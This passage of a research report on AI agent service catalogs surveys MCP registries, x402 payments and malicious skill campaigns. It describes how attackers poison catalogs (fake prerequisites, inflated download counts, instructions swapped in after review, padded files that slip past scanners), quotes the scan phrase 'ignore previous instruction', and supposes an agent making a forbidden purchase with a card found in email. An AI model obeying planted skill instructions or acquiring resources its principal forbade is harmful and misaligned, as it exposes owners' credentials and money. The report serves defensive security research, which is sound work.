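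Inflated claims were harder to catch than explicit instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 97% of the invented cards with explicit instructions but only 57% of those with inflated claims. GPT-5.5 caught 100% and 86%, respectively. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models that best resisted hidden instructions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so a model that reliably resists such instructions may still miss inflated claims.

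Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured whether judges detect bad text, not whether screening protects a working agent. A provider can pass screening with an honest-looking card, then misbehave when it receives a task or replace the card. The attackers in these tests also never revised a card after a judge rejected it, whereas the attackers in ToolHijacker and MCP-ITP did revise rejected tool descriptions.

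### Why success rates are not rates of harm

In all the attack experiments, the researchers made sure that a poisoned entry was there to find. An agent in ordinary use may never come across one. The chance that a task ends in harm is roughly a product of four factors:

P(harm) = P(poisoned entry in the catalog) × P(retrieved) × P(chosen or obeyed) × P(damage follows)

The experiments set the first factor to one, and those without a search stage also set the second to one. Nobody has measured how often a task involves a catalog with a poisoned entry for that kind of task, but suppose, for illustration, that it happens once in a thousand tasks. Even if ToolHijacker then succeeds 99% of the time, it affects only about one task in a thousand, and some of those will end with only a mediocre forecast. The single malicious card among 310 isn't an estimate of this rate, since the survey didn't record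 which cards agents use. The first factor isn't zero, though, because attackers have placed malicious skills in public marketplaces, which a later section covers.

Laboratory rates can also understate the danger. An attacker can target the most common requests, publish many entries and wait for thousands of agents to search. At Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 55% chance of at least one success:

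1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 0.55

However, real attempts aren't independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result. An attacker who fails would therefore do better to try a different text than to repeat the same one. The software in these experiments does this automatically.

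## Measurements of live catalogs and payments

Surveys of live catalogs show how many entries lead to working services, and x402's public payment records show whether anyone pays for them.

### Listings in MCP registries

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 entries for MCP servers from six public registries in late June and early July 2025. The official MCP Registry opened about two months later. Four of the registries are indexes that link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. The other two, npm and Smithery, host the code themselves. Several entries can point to the same server, so the number of distinct servers is lower.

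The table gives the main faults Li and Gao found in the four indexes. The last two columns show how many listings a stranger might be able to take over.

| Registry | Dead links | Empty projects | Owner deleted the account | Owner renamed the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 0.07% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 0% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 4.25% | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 0.04% | 1 | 1 |

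Across the four indexes, 1,379 of 52,539 links were dead, or 2.6%. This is much lower than the 53% that Al-Masri and Mahmoud found in the last UDDI registries. But MCP was less than eight months old, so the links had had little time to break.

An attacker can take over a registry listing because GitHub lets people reuse old account names. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days. An attacker can then register the name and recreate the project at the old address, and the registry will show the attacker's code under the original listing. If a developer renames an account instead, GitHub redirects old links to the new address until somebody claims the old name and recreates the project there. In 139 of the 304 renaming cases, the registry also had a second listing under the new account, so a user could easily pick the wrong one.

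The 516 exposed listings make up about 1% of the total. Li and Gao treated a name as available if GitHub reported no such account, and didn't try to claim any of the names. GitHub probably reports the same during the 90-day wait, so some names may not have been free yet.

They also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had pasted into public setup instructions on mcp.so. Five still worked, and an attacker could have used them to alter the developers' code. On npm, 408 groups of MCP packages had names that differed only in an added word, such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and in 81% of the groups the packages came from different maintainers. Many of these packages may be honest attempts to connect the same product, but an impostor's package would look just like them.

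A scan of the four indexes found only 18 servers with openly suspicious tool descriptions, mostly demonstrations for security researchers. There is little other evidence on how often catalogs contain poisoned entries, and this evidence is weak. The scan looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and attention-grabbing labels, so it would have missed the persuasive descriptions that worked best in the experiments.

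### Servers that answer on the open Internet

A listing doesn't show whether a remote server responds or requires authentication. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines connected to the Internet, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 replied correctly. They manually checked 100 of these, and 99 were MCP servers.

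Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.6%) required no credentials, so an agent that found one could use its tools. Another 2,312 required a fixed token or an access key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

Most of the open servers may have little to offer, since most of those in a random selection examined by Zhou and colleagues were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had mistakenly left without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. An agent looking for customer data would have had no obvious sign that the server was supposed to be private.

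Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that required an OAuth login and found at least one security flaw in each, 325 in total. The servers were not a random sample, because the tests worked only on those that let a new client register automatically and complete a login.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) drew on eleven sources, including registries, code-hosting sites, Internet scanners and public records of website certificates. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 distinct servers. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the results three days later. Padilla interprets this as rapid turnover among short-lived projects, but a temporary fault would produce the same result, and Padilla did not scan again to check whether any of the servers came back.

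Padilla found that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, but not all of these were open to anyone. Many required a key or a fixed token, though some of the tokens were empty or easy to guess. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of the 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools. That is well below the 40.6% in Zhou and colleagues' study, perhaps because servers that developers advertise differ from those that a search engine for exposed machines finds.

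Neither study is close to a complete count. Padilla cites an estimate from the scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026. None of these methods can count servers on private networks or on users' own computers.

### ARD catalogs and registries

Public ARD catalogs are much rarer. At the end of July 2026, API Evangelist found nine among 37,751 reachable domains, including those of Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face. Only four passed ARD's official test, and none met every requirement of both ARD and the underlying AI Catalog format. Airtable's catalog failed because it contained a field that ARD's own documentation site still described.

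Four of the nine publishers left out the sample queries, which ARD search relies on, and two left out descriptions. Few publishers used the other ways to announce a catalog. One added the line to robots.txt, one put a link in its web pages, and none created the DNS records.

API Evangelist checked 127 domains belonging to the eleven companies behind the standard and found catalogs from only two of the companies, Hugging Face and Cisco. Cisco's catalog, a reference implementation meant as a model for other developers, failed the official test.

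Four registries answered ARD searches, but one blocked programs that weren't web browsers, so the official tool couldn't test it. API Evangelist also found no client that queried any of the four unless a developer had connected it by hand. A company that published a catalog in July therefore had little reason to expect an agent to read it.

The survey took its domains from API Evangelist's directory of companies that offer APIs, so the share across the whole web is probably lower. The survey also predates the renamed catalog file and Google's Lighthouse test, so the number may have grown.

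Other formats for describing services to software are just as scarce. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, two of them, MCP Server Cards and API Catalogs, appeared on fewer than 15 of 200,000 leading domains in April 2026. Agent Cards appeared on an even smaller share of domains, with 310 valid ones in the survey of 36.1 million domains described earlier.

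### From 25,163 listings to 249 earners

Payments to services listed in Coinbase's Bazaar are public, so they can be compared with the listings. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* for Base, Coinbase's own blockchain and the main one for x402. In June 2026, they downloaded the catalog and looked up what each listing's payment address had received.

| What they counted | Number |
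|---|---|
| Listings that accept payment on Base | 25,163 |
| Distinct payees named in those listings | 811 |
| Payees that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Payees that had received at least $10 in total | 249 |

The largest drop comes from repeated listings. Two payees had generated 77% of the listings from templates and together had earned only about $2,234. Among the 624 payees with any income, the median total was $3.96. A single test payment is enough to put a payee in that group, so Ling and colleagues added the $10 threshold. The $10 figure is arbitrary, but the number of payees falls quickly as the threshold rises, and only 97 had received $100 or more.

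Of the 811 payees, 187 had never received a payment on Base, even though Coinbase's documentation says that an endpoint enters the catalog only after its first payment settles. Some sellers may have been paid on another blockchain, or may have changed their payment address after Coinbase listed them. The entry requirement doesn't guarantee that a listed seller has a sales record on Base. For example, 185 of the 259 listings that offered the "upto" scheme used the same address, which had never received a payment there.

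Ling and colleagues also sent one request, without paying, to each of the 910 hosts in the listings. 805 hosts replied, but only 474 (52% of the 910) returned a live payment request. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers tried only one endpoint per host and one type of web request, so they would have missed services that accept only another type. Bazaar's search also hides endpoints with no recent activity, so an agent might never see many of the dead ones.

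### Sorting 136.7 million payments

The funnel covers only sellers in the Bazaar. Ling and colleagues then examined all x402 payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The blockchain doesn't label payments as x402, so they counted a USDC transfer if the payer had signed an authorisation for it and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million.

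Investigators usually detect fake trading by looking for regular timing, identical amounts or many wallets funded from a common source. These clues don't work well for agent payments because a genuine agent is also automated, may pay the same tenth of a cent thousands of times, and may be funded by a company account that also funds hundreds of other agents. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever reached someone outside the group of wallets that sent it.

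They traced where each wallet's money came from and where the payee sent it afterwards. They grouped wallets into a cluster if the same unusual source had funded them or if their addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. Exchanges and other services that fund wallets for everyone didn't count as a link. They then sorted every payment into one of three categories:

| Category | Evidence | Share of payments | Value |
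|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a cluster that paid nobody outside it | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and payee belonged to the same cluster, but some money left it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payee was outside the payer's cluster, or the payer belonged to no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds.

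The largest internal cluster belongs to lnpay, a payment service that appears in the catalog. A single source gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address. The address received $415,765 and returned 98.3% of it to the original source. Because a little money left the cluster, Ling and colleagues classified the payments as internal, not fictitious. They don't accuse lnpay of fraud. A company that holds money for many customers could move it this way while providing a real service, but those transfers aren't purchases from independent sellers.

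The internal category is accurate only if the links between wallets are correct. Ling and colleagues tested this by discarding every internal cluster based only on common funding. The combined share of fictitious and internal payments fell from 85.0% to 72.4%, still a large majority.

### Why independent demand has such a wide range

To get an upper limit on independent demand, Ling and colleagues subtracted only the value of the fictitious payments:

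$44,121,384 − $23,862,638 = $20,258,746

This limit includes all internal payments as possible demand, in case they reflect real customers of a company such as lnpay. Without them, the limit is $12.8 million.

For the lower figure, Ling and colleagues counted only unattributed payments to payees in the Bazaar, totaling $187,861. The rest of the $12.8 million went to addresses they couldn't identify. Some may belong to genuine sellers that never registered in the catalog, and others may be ordinary wallets. By this account, independent demand is between $187,861 and $20.3 million, a hundredfold range.

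The lower figure isn't a strict minimum, because a seller could have paid itself from a wallet that the researchers failed to link to it, and that payment would count as independent. The researchers also trained statistical models on hand-labelled payers, and the models classified 88% of payers in the unattributed group as behaving like manufactured ones. Ling and colleagues treat this only as an estimate, because the people who labelled the examples may have mistaken ordinary agents for manufactured payers.

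The number of wallets making payments fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 118,764 in November and 46,791 in December. The payment count alone doesn't show this decline, because payments rose to 64.3 million in November. Payments per wallet rose from 23 in October to 920 in December, as a few operators sent far more payments and most of the other wallets stopped making them.

### Why published totals disagree

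Coinbase presented much larger numbers as evidence of growth. In April 2026, Prince and Organ reported more than 165 million transactions, about $50 million in volume and over 480,000 "agents transacting". The last figure almost certainly counts wallets rather than agents. Ling and colleagues found 491,587 paying addresses on Base by June, and one operator can control hundreds of them.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted x402 payments on Base as part of *The Web4 Agent Economy*, a study of agents that use blockchains. Over 30 days ending in early August, they recorded 11.64 million payments worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They describe this as an active market with a broad base of sellers, but they counted any address that received a payment as a seller, and they didn't group wallets by owner or filter out self-payments. The Bazaar's Base listings had only 811 payees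 in June, so most of those sellers can't have been in the catalog.

Jin and colleagues measured an average of about 388,000 payments a day in July. Ling and colleagues report that on 9 June one payer began sending payments to one payee, which raised the daily total by about 395,000. Neither study shows whether that pair was still active in July, but if it was, it could account for most of the market that Jin and colleagues measured.

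| Source | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and Organ | To April 2026 | Not specified | Over 165 million | About $50 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | Base | 11.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

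The last row comes from *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for TRM Labs, which traces money on blockchains. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports another count, by the analysis company Chainalysis, of over 138 million payments on Base. That count runs to September, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). But Ling and colleagues had already counted almost as many by June, and Jin and colleagues counted millions more in July, so the three studies can't all be using the same definition of an x402 payment.

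Estimates of payment value can differ even more. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from the data company Allium, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles.

Jin and colleagues found a similar gap between registration and use in EIP-8004, a system for recording agents' identities on a blockchain. It held 386,665 identities, of which 20,922 advertised an MCP service. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the user feedback about agents. The researchers also sampled 605 wallets linked to MCP services, of which 445 had sent at least one transaction since January. But these were transactions such as token transfers and trades, which don't show that anyone had used the advertised services.

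### Whether a model or a script chose the service

Even a genuine payment to an independent seller may not involve a language model. A developer can write a short script that requests a forecast from Acme every morning and pays for it through x402. The blockchain record would be identical to one left by the concert organiser's agent after it searched the Bazaar, compared several sellers and picked Acme.

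Hodge tried to estimate how much of the spending comes from agents. He removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests. The looser one counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also required that the pattern continue for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. The tests attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining spending to agents, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million.

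Both tests assume that agents shop around. As Hodge acknowledges, an agent that does one job and always pays the same price would look like a script. A script that works through a fixed list of sellers would pay varying prices, so it could be mistaken for an agent. The ten-buyer rule also might not exclude a fleet of wallets as large as lnpay's.

Ling and colleagues found that wallets paying services in the catalog, outside the known clusters, were much busier at some hours of the day than others, while wallets making fictitious payments were almost equally active around the clock. This suggests that people start much of the genuine activity, perhaps by giving tasks to agents or by using ordinary programs that pay through x402.

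The blockchain also doesn't record how the buyer found the seller. The developer may have typed in the address, a person may have approved the purchase, or an agent may have found the service alone. Coinbase operates the Bazaar's search and handles 64% of x402 payments on Base, so it is well placed to match searches with later purchases. Prince and Organ's published totals cover only transactions, volume and agents. So the payment data can't show how often a catalog led an agent to buy something that nobody had chosen for it.

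### Ranking by payment activity

The Bazaar's quality score includes the number of payments and the number of distinct buyers. The measurements suggest that a catalog that ranks services by payment activity relies on a signal sellers can fake cheaply, but nobody has tested this directly.

A seller that pays itself spends almost nothing, because it gets the money back and the facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fee. Ling and colleagues estimate those fees at about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. Only $6,917 left the lnpay cluster over its 31.6 million payments.

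Distinct buyers are only slightly harder to fake than payments. Suppose a competitor of Acme sets up 1,000 wallets and has each buy one of its forecasts for a tenth of a cent. The competitor pays itself $1 in total. Its listing then appears to have 1,000 customers, so the concert organiser's agent may rank it above Acme.

Sellers seem to respond to payment fees. Coinbase began charging a fee for each payment on 1 January 2026, and the daily total dropped by about 684,000. However, several large fleets of wallets shut down around the same time, so Ling and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

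There is less evidence that sellers have used this method to climb the Bazaar's rankings. The six payees in the catalog that had received more than $100,000 had at most 58 listings each, and the two with thousands of listings had received very little. Operators may have had other reasons to inflate their counts. For example, the website x402scan ranks services by number of transactions, and promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens cite payment volume as a sign of success.

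Coinbase describes 70 selected services at the top of Agentic.Market, which a seller can't outrank by paying itself. This limits the damage from self-payments, but it doesn't help an agent that needs something the 70 don't offer. Prince and Organ's announcement mentions no filter for self-payments.

Coinbase could make the score harder to manipulate by counting linked wallets as one buyer. In Ling and colleagues' data, the busiest 112 wallets accounted for half of all payments on Base, but counted by operator, just three accounted for half, which suggests that the change would make a large difference. However, a company that manages wallets for thousands of real customers might also count as one buyer, and honest sellers that serve those customers would then lose rank.

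## Reported attacks through public catalogs

The 2025 scan of MCP registries described earlier found only 18 openly suspicious servers. About half a year later, a large, coordinated attack began on a public marketplace for skills.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and use the owner's accounts. The developer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Owners extend it with skills from its public marketplace, ClawHub. In January 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account and a file of instructions could publish there, according to the security company Snyk. ClawHub required no signature or security review.

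Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese security company's response team, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January and the start of a mass upload to 31 January. Koi Security (2026) disclosed the attack on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

Most of the skills imitated things people were already looking for. Koi Security lists 29 with names close to ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", along with 57 YouTube utilities and 111 cryptocurrency tools. The attackers also published many near-copies of the same skill, so deleting one left the others available. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 28 versions of an "auto-updater" that differed only in a random ending.

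A typical skill contained almost no code, so antivirus programs had nothing to detect. Its documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long, claimed that the skill needed another program first. Windows users had to download an archive, password-protected so that scanners couldn't look inside. Mac users had to paste a command into their terminal. The command installed what most investigators identified as Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, the keys to remote servers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

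Six of the skills that Koi Security found worked differently. One of them, rankaj, posed as a weather tool. Antiy CERT found that it fetched real data from a public weather service while sending the attacker a file containing the owner's access keys for paid AI models. The concert organiser's agent could have received a correct forecast from it and seen no sign that anything was wrong. Two others contained a backdoor hidden in working code. The backdoor gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone used the skill to search a betting market.

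Koi Security's Oren Yomtov found the campaign by auditing every skill on ClawHub with his own OpenClaw agent, then checking each finding himself. OpenSourceMalware found its first malicious skill within minutes because many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph.

Removal was slower. OpenSourceMalware contacted Steinberger several times before he replied, and Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reports that he admitted the registry could not be secured. According to a GitHub notice on 3 February, the maintainers had removed the skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy CERT still found 60 live ones, with 14,285 downloads in total. Snyk found that a new copy of a deleted skill already had nearly 100 installations.

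It is unclear whether the attackers faked the popularity of their skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills appear above honest ones. Koi Security, OpenSourceMalware and VirusTotal, which investigated the campaign at the time, report no such inflation. Download counts would have been easy to inflate. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that he had pushed a test skill past 4,000 downloads by requesting it in a loop. The almost 7,000 downloads that OpenSourceMalware recorded for the busiest account are therefore a poor guide to the number of victims.

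### Why the counts differ

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | What they examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1 February | All 2,857 skills then listed | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills it linked to the attackers | 386 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's whole history, including deleted skills | 1,184 |
| Koi Security | 16 February | The marketplace as it grew to over 10,700 skills | 824 |

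Antiy CERT published its count of 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills eleven days before Koi Security reported 824, although Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, describe a total that rose from 341 to 1,184 as the investigation widened. The two counts differ mainly in scope. Antiy CERT included skills that ClawHub had already deleted, and it may have counted several versions of one skill separately. ClawHub had 3,498 skills left at that point, but most of the 1,184 were no longer among them, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498 would not give the malicious share of the marketplace.

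Koi Security's first count was 11.9% of the skills on offer, and its second was 7.7%. The second count appears to be a running total that includes skills the maintainers had removed, so the share still available in mid-February was probably lower than 7.7%.

Security Affairs reported "400+" skills, presumably by adding the two groups OpenSourceMalware described, a first of 28 and a second of 386. That sum probably counts some skills twice, because OpenSourceMalware's own breakdown by publisher totals 386 and includes the accounts behind the first group.

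Investigators also disagree about what counts as malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, judged only 49 (1.9%) likely to be malicious. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's figure of about 17% for the platform's first weeks. Timing could explain much of this gap, because the attackers uploaded most of their skills within a few days and the maintainers soon deleted many of them. The investigators also used different tests. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged both deliberate malware and carelessly written skills, such as those with passwords in their code.

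The sources differ most on who published how many:

| Account | OpenSourceMalware | Antiy CERT |
|---|---|---|
| hightower6eu | 354 | 677 |
| sakaen736jih | Not listed | 390 |
| moonshine-100rze | Not listed | 60 |
| zaycv | 8 | 19 |
| jordanprater | 16 | 10 |

VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from hightower6eu by 2 February and found all of them malicious. The three figures for that account rise as the counts become later and broader. Date and scope can't explain the difference in jordanprater's figures, because the later and broader count is lower. Antiy CERT attributes the 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, but nobody has established how many people were behind them. OpenSourceMalware linked two of the accounts because skills from one downloaded malware from the other's GitHub page.

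### Who selected and ran the skills

VirusTotal writes that most users found and installed skills through ClawHub themselves. Antiy CERT describes a trick in which people read the documentation and ran the command. In these accounts, a person both chose the entry and carried out the harmful step.

Unit 42 describes the same fake prerequisites as instructions to the agent, which would decode and run the command itself. Both could have happened, since OpenClaw can use a terminal. Koi Security's report, narrated in the voice of Yomtov's agent, mentions that the agent regularly fetched new skills. ClawHavoc is good evidence that attackers can fill a public catalog with malware. The evidence that agents picked it is weak, because none of these investigators counted how many installations began with an agent's choice.

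### An email tool that turned harmful

The first known malicious MCP server appeared in September 2025. A developer copied the code of an MCP server made by the email company Postmark and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had never put its own server on npm, so the name was free. After about 15 harmless versions, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address.

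ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful version to 17 September. If both are right, the package was clean for about two days, and many of its users may have installed it after it became harmful. Koi Security, which discovered the change, presented the package as a tool that developers had trusted for months, but these dates suggest a much shorter period.

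The damage is equally uncertain. Koi Security estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those 300 as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. But Paubox puts the package's total downloads at 1,643, only slightly more than Koi's weekly figure, and a download doesn't show that anyone sent email through the tool.

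Developers chose and installed the package themselves, and their agents then used it without being able to see the hidden copy. The package's developer deleted it from npm after Koi Security contacted him, but this didn't affect existing installations.

### DeepSeek-Claw

CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-06* (2026), a monthly summary from the European Union's cybersecurity service, reports on a malicious skill that posed as a link between OpenClaw and the AI company DeepSeek. The report relays research by the security company Zscaler, which identified the campaign in March (Wani, 2026, *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader*).

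The skill's instructions gave two ways to install it. One was a Windows command that silently installed Remcos, a remote-control program that logged keystrokes and stole browser sessions. The other was a set of manual steps that installed GhostLoader, which stole passwords, server keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Wani also lists 13 similar projects on GitHub, some disguised as tools for other AI products.

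In Wani's account, a developer downloads the skill, and then the developer or an agent runs the command. CyCraft's *Exploiting OpenClaw* says that a user or an agent might download the skill. Neither source gives an example of an agent finding the skill unprompted, and Wani does not say how many victims there were. The skill was also in an ordinary GitHub project, so the case shows the danger of following a skill's instructions more clearly than the danger of searching a catalog.

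### A planted skill that an agent picked

The clearest case of an agent choosing a planted entry comes from a test on the live marketplace. In March 2026, researchers at the security company Silverfort published a skill on ClawHub for managing Outlook email and calendars. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes what they did next:

1. They found that one function for adding to a skill's download count was open to anyone and had no limits.
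2. They called it more than 20,000 times, which took their skill to the top of its category within minutes.
3. They recorded about 3,900 runs of the skill in six days, in more than 50 cities. Each run sent them the user's name and network domain.
4. They asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs and explained that it had the highest score.

ClawHub calculated that score partly from how well a skill's text matched the request and partly from its download count. The agent had no way to detect that the downloads were fake. The attack demonstrated, in a working catalog, the weakness suspected in the Bazaar's ranking by payments.

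Silverfort reports only one case in which its own agent chose the skill. It doesn't give a success rate, which laboratory experiments on poisoning provide. It also doesn't say whether people or agents selected the skill in the 3,900 other runs, which may include many by the same user. ClawHub's team fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report.

Researchers at Air Security used a different method in June. Li and colleagues report that they got a skill through review at a community repository, then advertised it on Instagram to designers and marketers. The skill directed agents to a web page for documentation. Once enough people had responded to the advertisement and installed the skill, the researchers put their instructions on that page. Agents fetched the instructions, and the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 of them.

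### What the marketplaces changed

ClawHub first added a reporting feature. According to Antiy CERT, each logged-in user can have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hides a skill once three people have reported it. Antiy CERT considered the feature necessary but far from sufficient. It relies on users noticing a theft that the attacker designed to be invisible, and a few accounts working together could presumably hide an honest competitor's skill.

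ClawHub then began checking new skills with VirusTotal and a second automated scanner, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of the skills they flagged. On 1 June, it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills and document what each one does.

Publisher checks show less sign of progress. Li and colleagues write that no marketplace ties a skill to a verified identity, so nobody could have told the 12 ClawHavoc accounts from honest newcomers in advance. They recommend signatures from verified publishers, which would have the same limits as signatures on Agent Cards.

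### Malicious skills after the clean-up

ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Unit 42 examined the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

Two of them targeted users of TradingView, a website for financial charts, with the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. One had passed ClawHub's automated audit, and the other had no verdict. A third skill began with a malicious command and was padded with 22 MB of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had exposed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

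The other two skills made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, gave advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, the agent downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, with instructions to always use the publisher's referral links. In effect, installing the skill gave the agent a small private catalog that the publisher could change at any time. The other, letssendit, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

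The five skills show that known tricks still got past the scanners months after ClawHavoc. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so the count doesn't indicate how common such skills are.

A larger campaign ran on another marketplace, skills.sh, throughout July. Attackers copied real skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless while they gained users. The attackers later added instructions for agents to collect passwords and server keys, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations. Zenity Labs, which found the campaign, stresses that this figure counts downloads, not victims. Li and colleagues don't establish whether people or agents selected the skills.

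The platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of Zenity's warning, much faster than ClawHub had acted in February. But other sites had already copied the listings, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users had to delete installed copies by hand. The skill format has no way to recall installed copies.

### What security firms can and cannot find

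Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Koi Security and Silverfort used their reports to introduce free scanning tools for OpenClaw, and Unit 42's report lists its parent company's products. Several firms analysed the malware independently, so this commercial interest is no reason to doubt those findings. Loose estimates of harm, such as the 15,000 stolen emails a day, call for more caution.

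The firms are also more likely to find attacks they can easily search for. They can scan thousands of skills for an encoded command or a known criminal server, and one address linked most of the skills in ClawHavoc. A skill that works but exaggerates its quality, or steers an agent towards an inferior service, leaves no such trace. The reported cases are therefore mostly crude thefts, though subtler manipulation may be just as common.

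Investigators mostly examine published files and download counts, which don't show how a skill got onto someone's computer. To learn whether an agent chose it, they would need the agent's logs from before the installation, which belong to the victims.

The record doesn't include undetected attacks. Every scanner that checked Air Security's skill passed it, and the public knows about it only because the researchers disclosed it. Air Security also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or 12%, rely on instructions from outside pages that someone could change in the same way. Most are probably harmless, but scanning a skill's own files can't show which ones will stay harmless.

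## Evidence on unplanned resource acquisition

The attacks described so far depended on someone trying to mislead an agent or its owner. But an agent can also acquire things its principal never planned for, even when every catalog entry is honest.

### Unforeseen and forbidden acquisitions

Suppose the concert organiser tells her agent to build a website for the show and lets it buy whatever the site needs. The agent subscribes to a monitoring service for $40 a month. She permitted the purchase but didn't foresee it. Now suppose she tells the agent to use only free services, and it subscribes anyway with a card number it finds in her email. She has forbidden that purchase, even though the payment goes through.

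Clearer instructions, a lower spending limit or a question at the right moment can prevent an unforeseen purchase. An agent that makes a forbidden purchase has already disregarded an instruction, so these measures may not stop it, and something outside the model has to block the purchase.

Access is also easy to confuse with permission, because a system will accept an agent's request with a working password even if the principal never agreed to it.

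### How catalogs could widen both

The argument that catalogs make unplanned acquisition more likely starts with how an agent is reviewed before it runs. A reviewer can read the descriptions of ten fixed tools and also consider them in pairs, since two tools that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, for example if one reads private files and the other sends email. A list of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten tools and 499,500 for a thousand. Reviewing a thousand tools this way is impractical, but the list at least stays the same until someone changes it.

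The services an agent can reach through a searchable catalog depend on what other people publish, so a reviewer can't assess them all in advance. New entries may also give agents more power than old ones. For its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, classified more than 1,000 finance-related MCP servers by how much autonomy they give an agent. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let agents carry out actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. AISI relied on public listings and didn't check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed.

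Stripe Projects also lets people share sets of services. According to Stripe, a user can create a link that lists the services in a project, and anyone who starts a project from that link gets a new instance of each one. With a template, one command copies an app and sets up every service it needs. An agent that accepts a template therefore acquires every service the template's author included.

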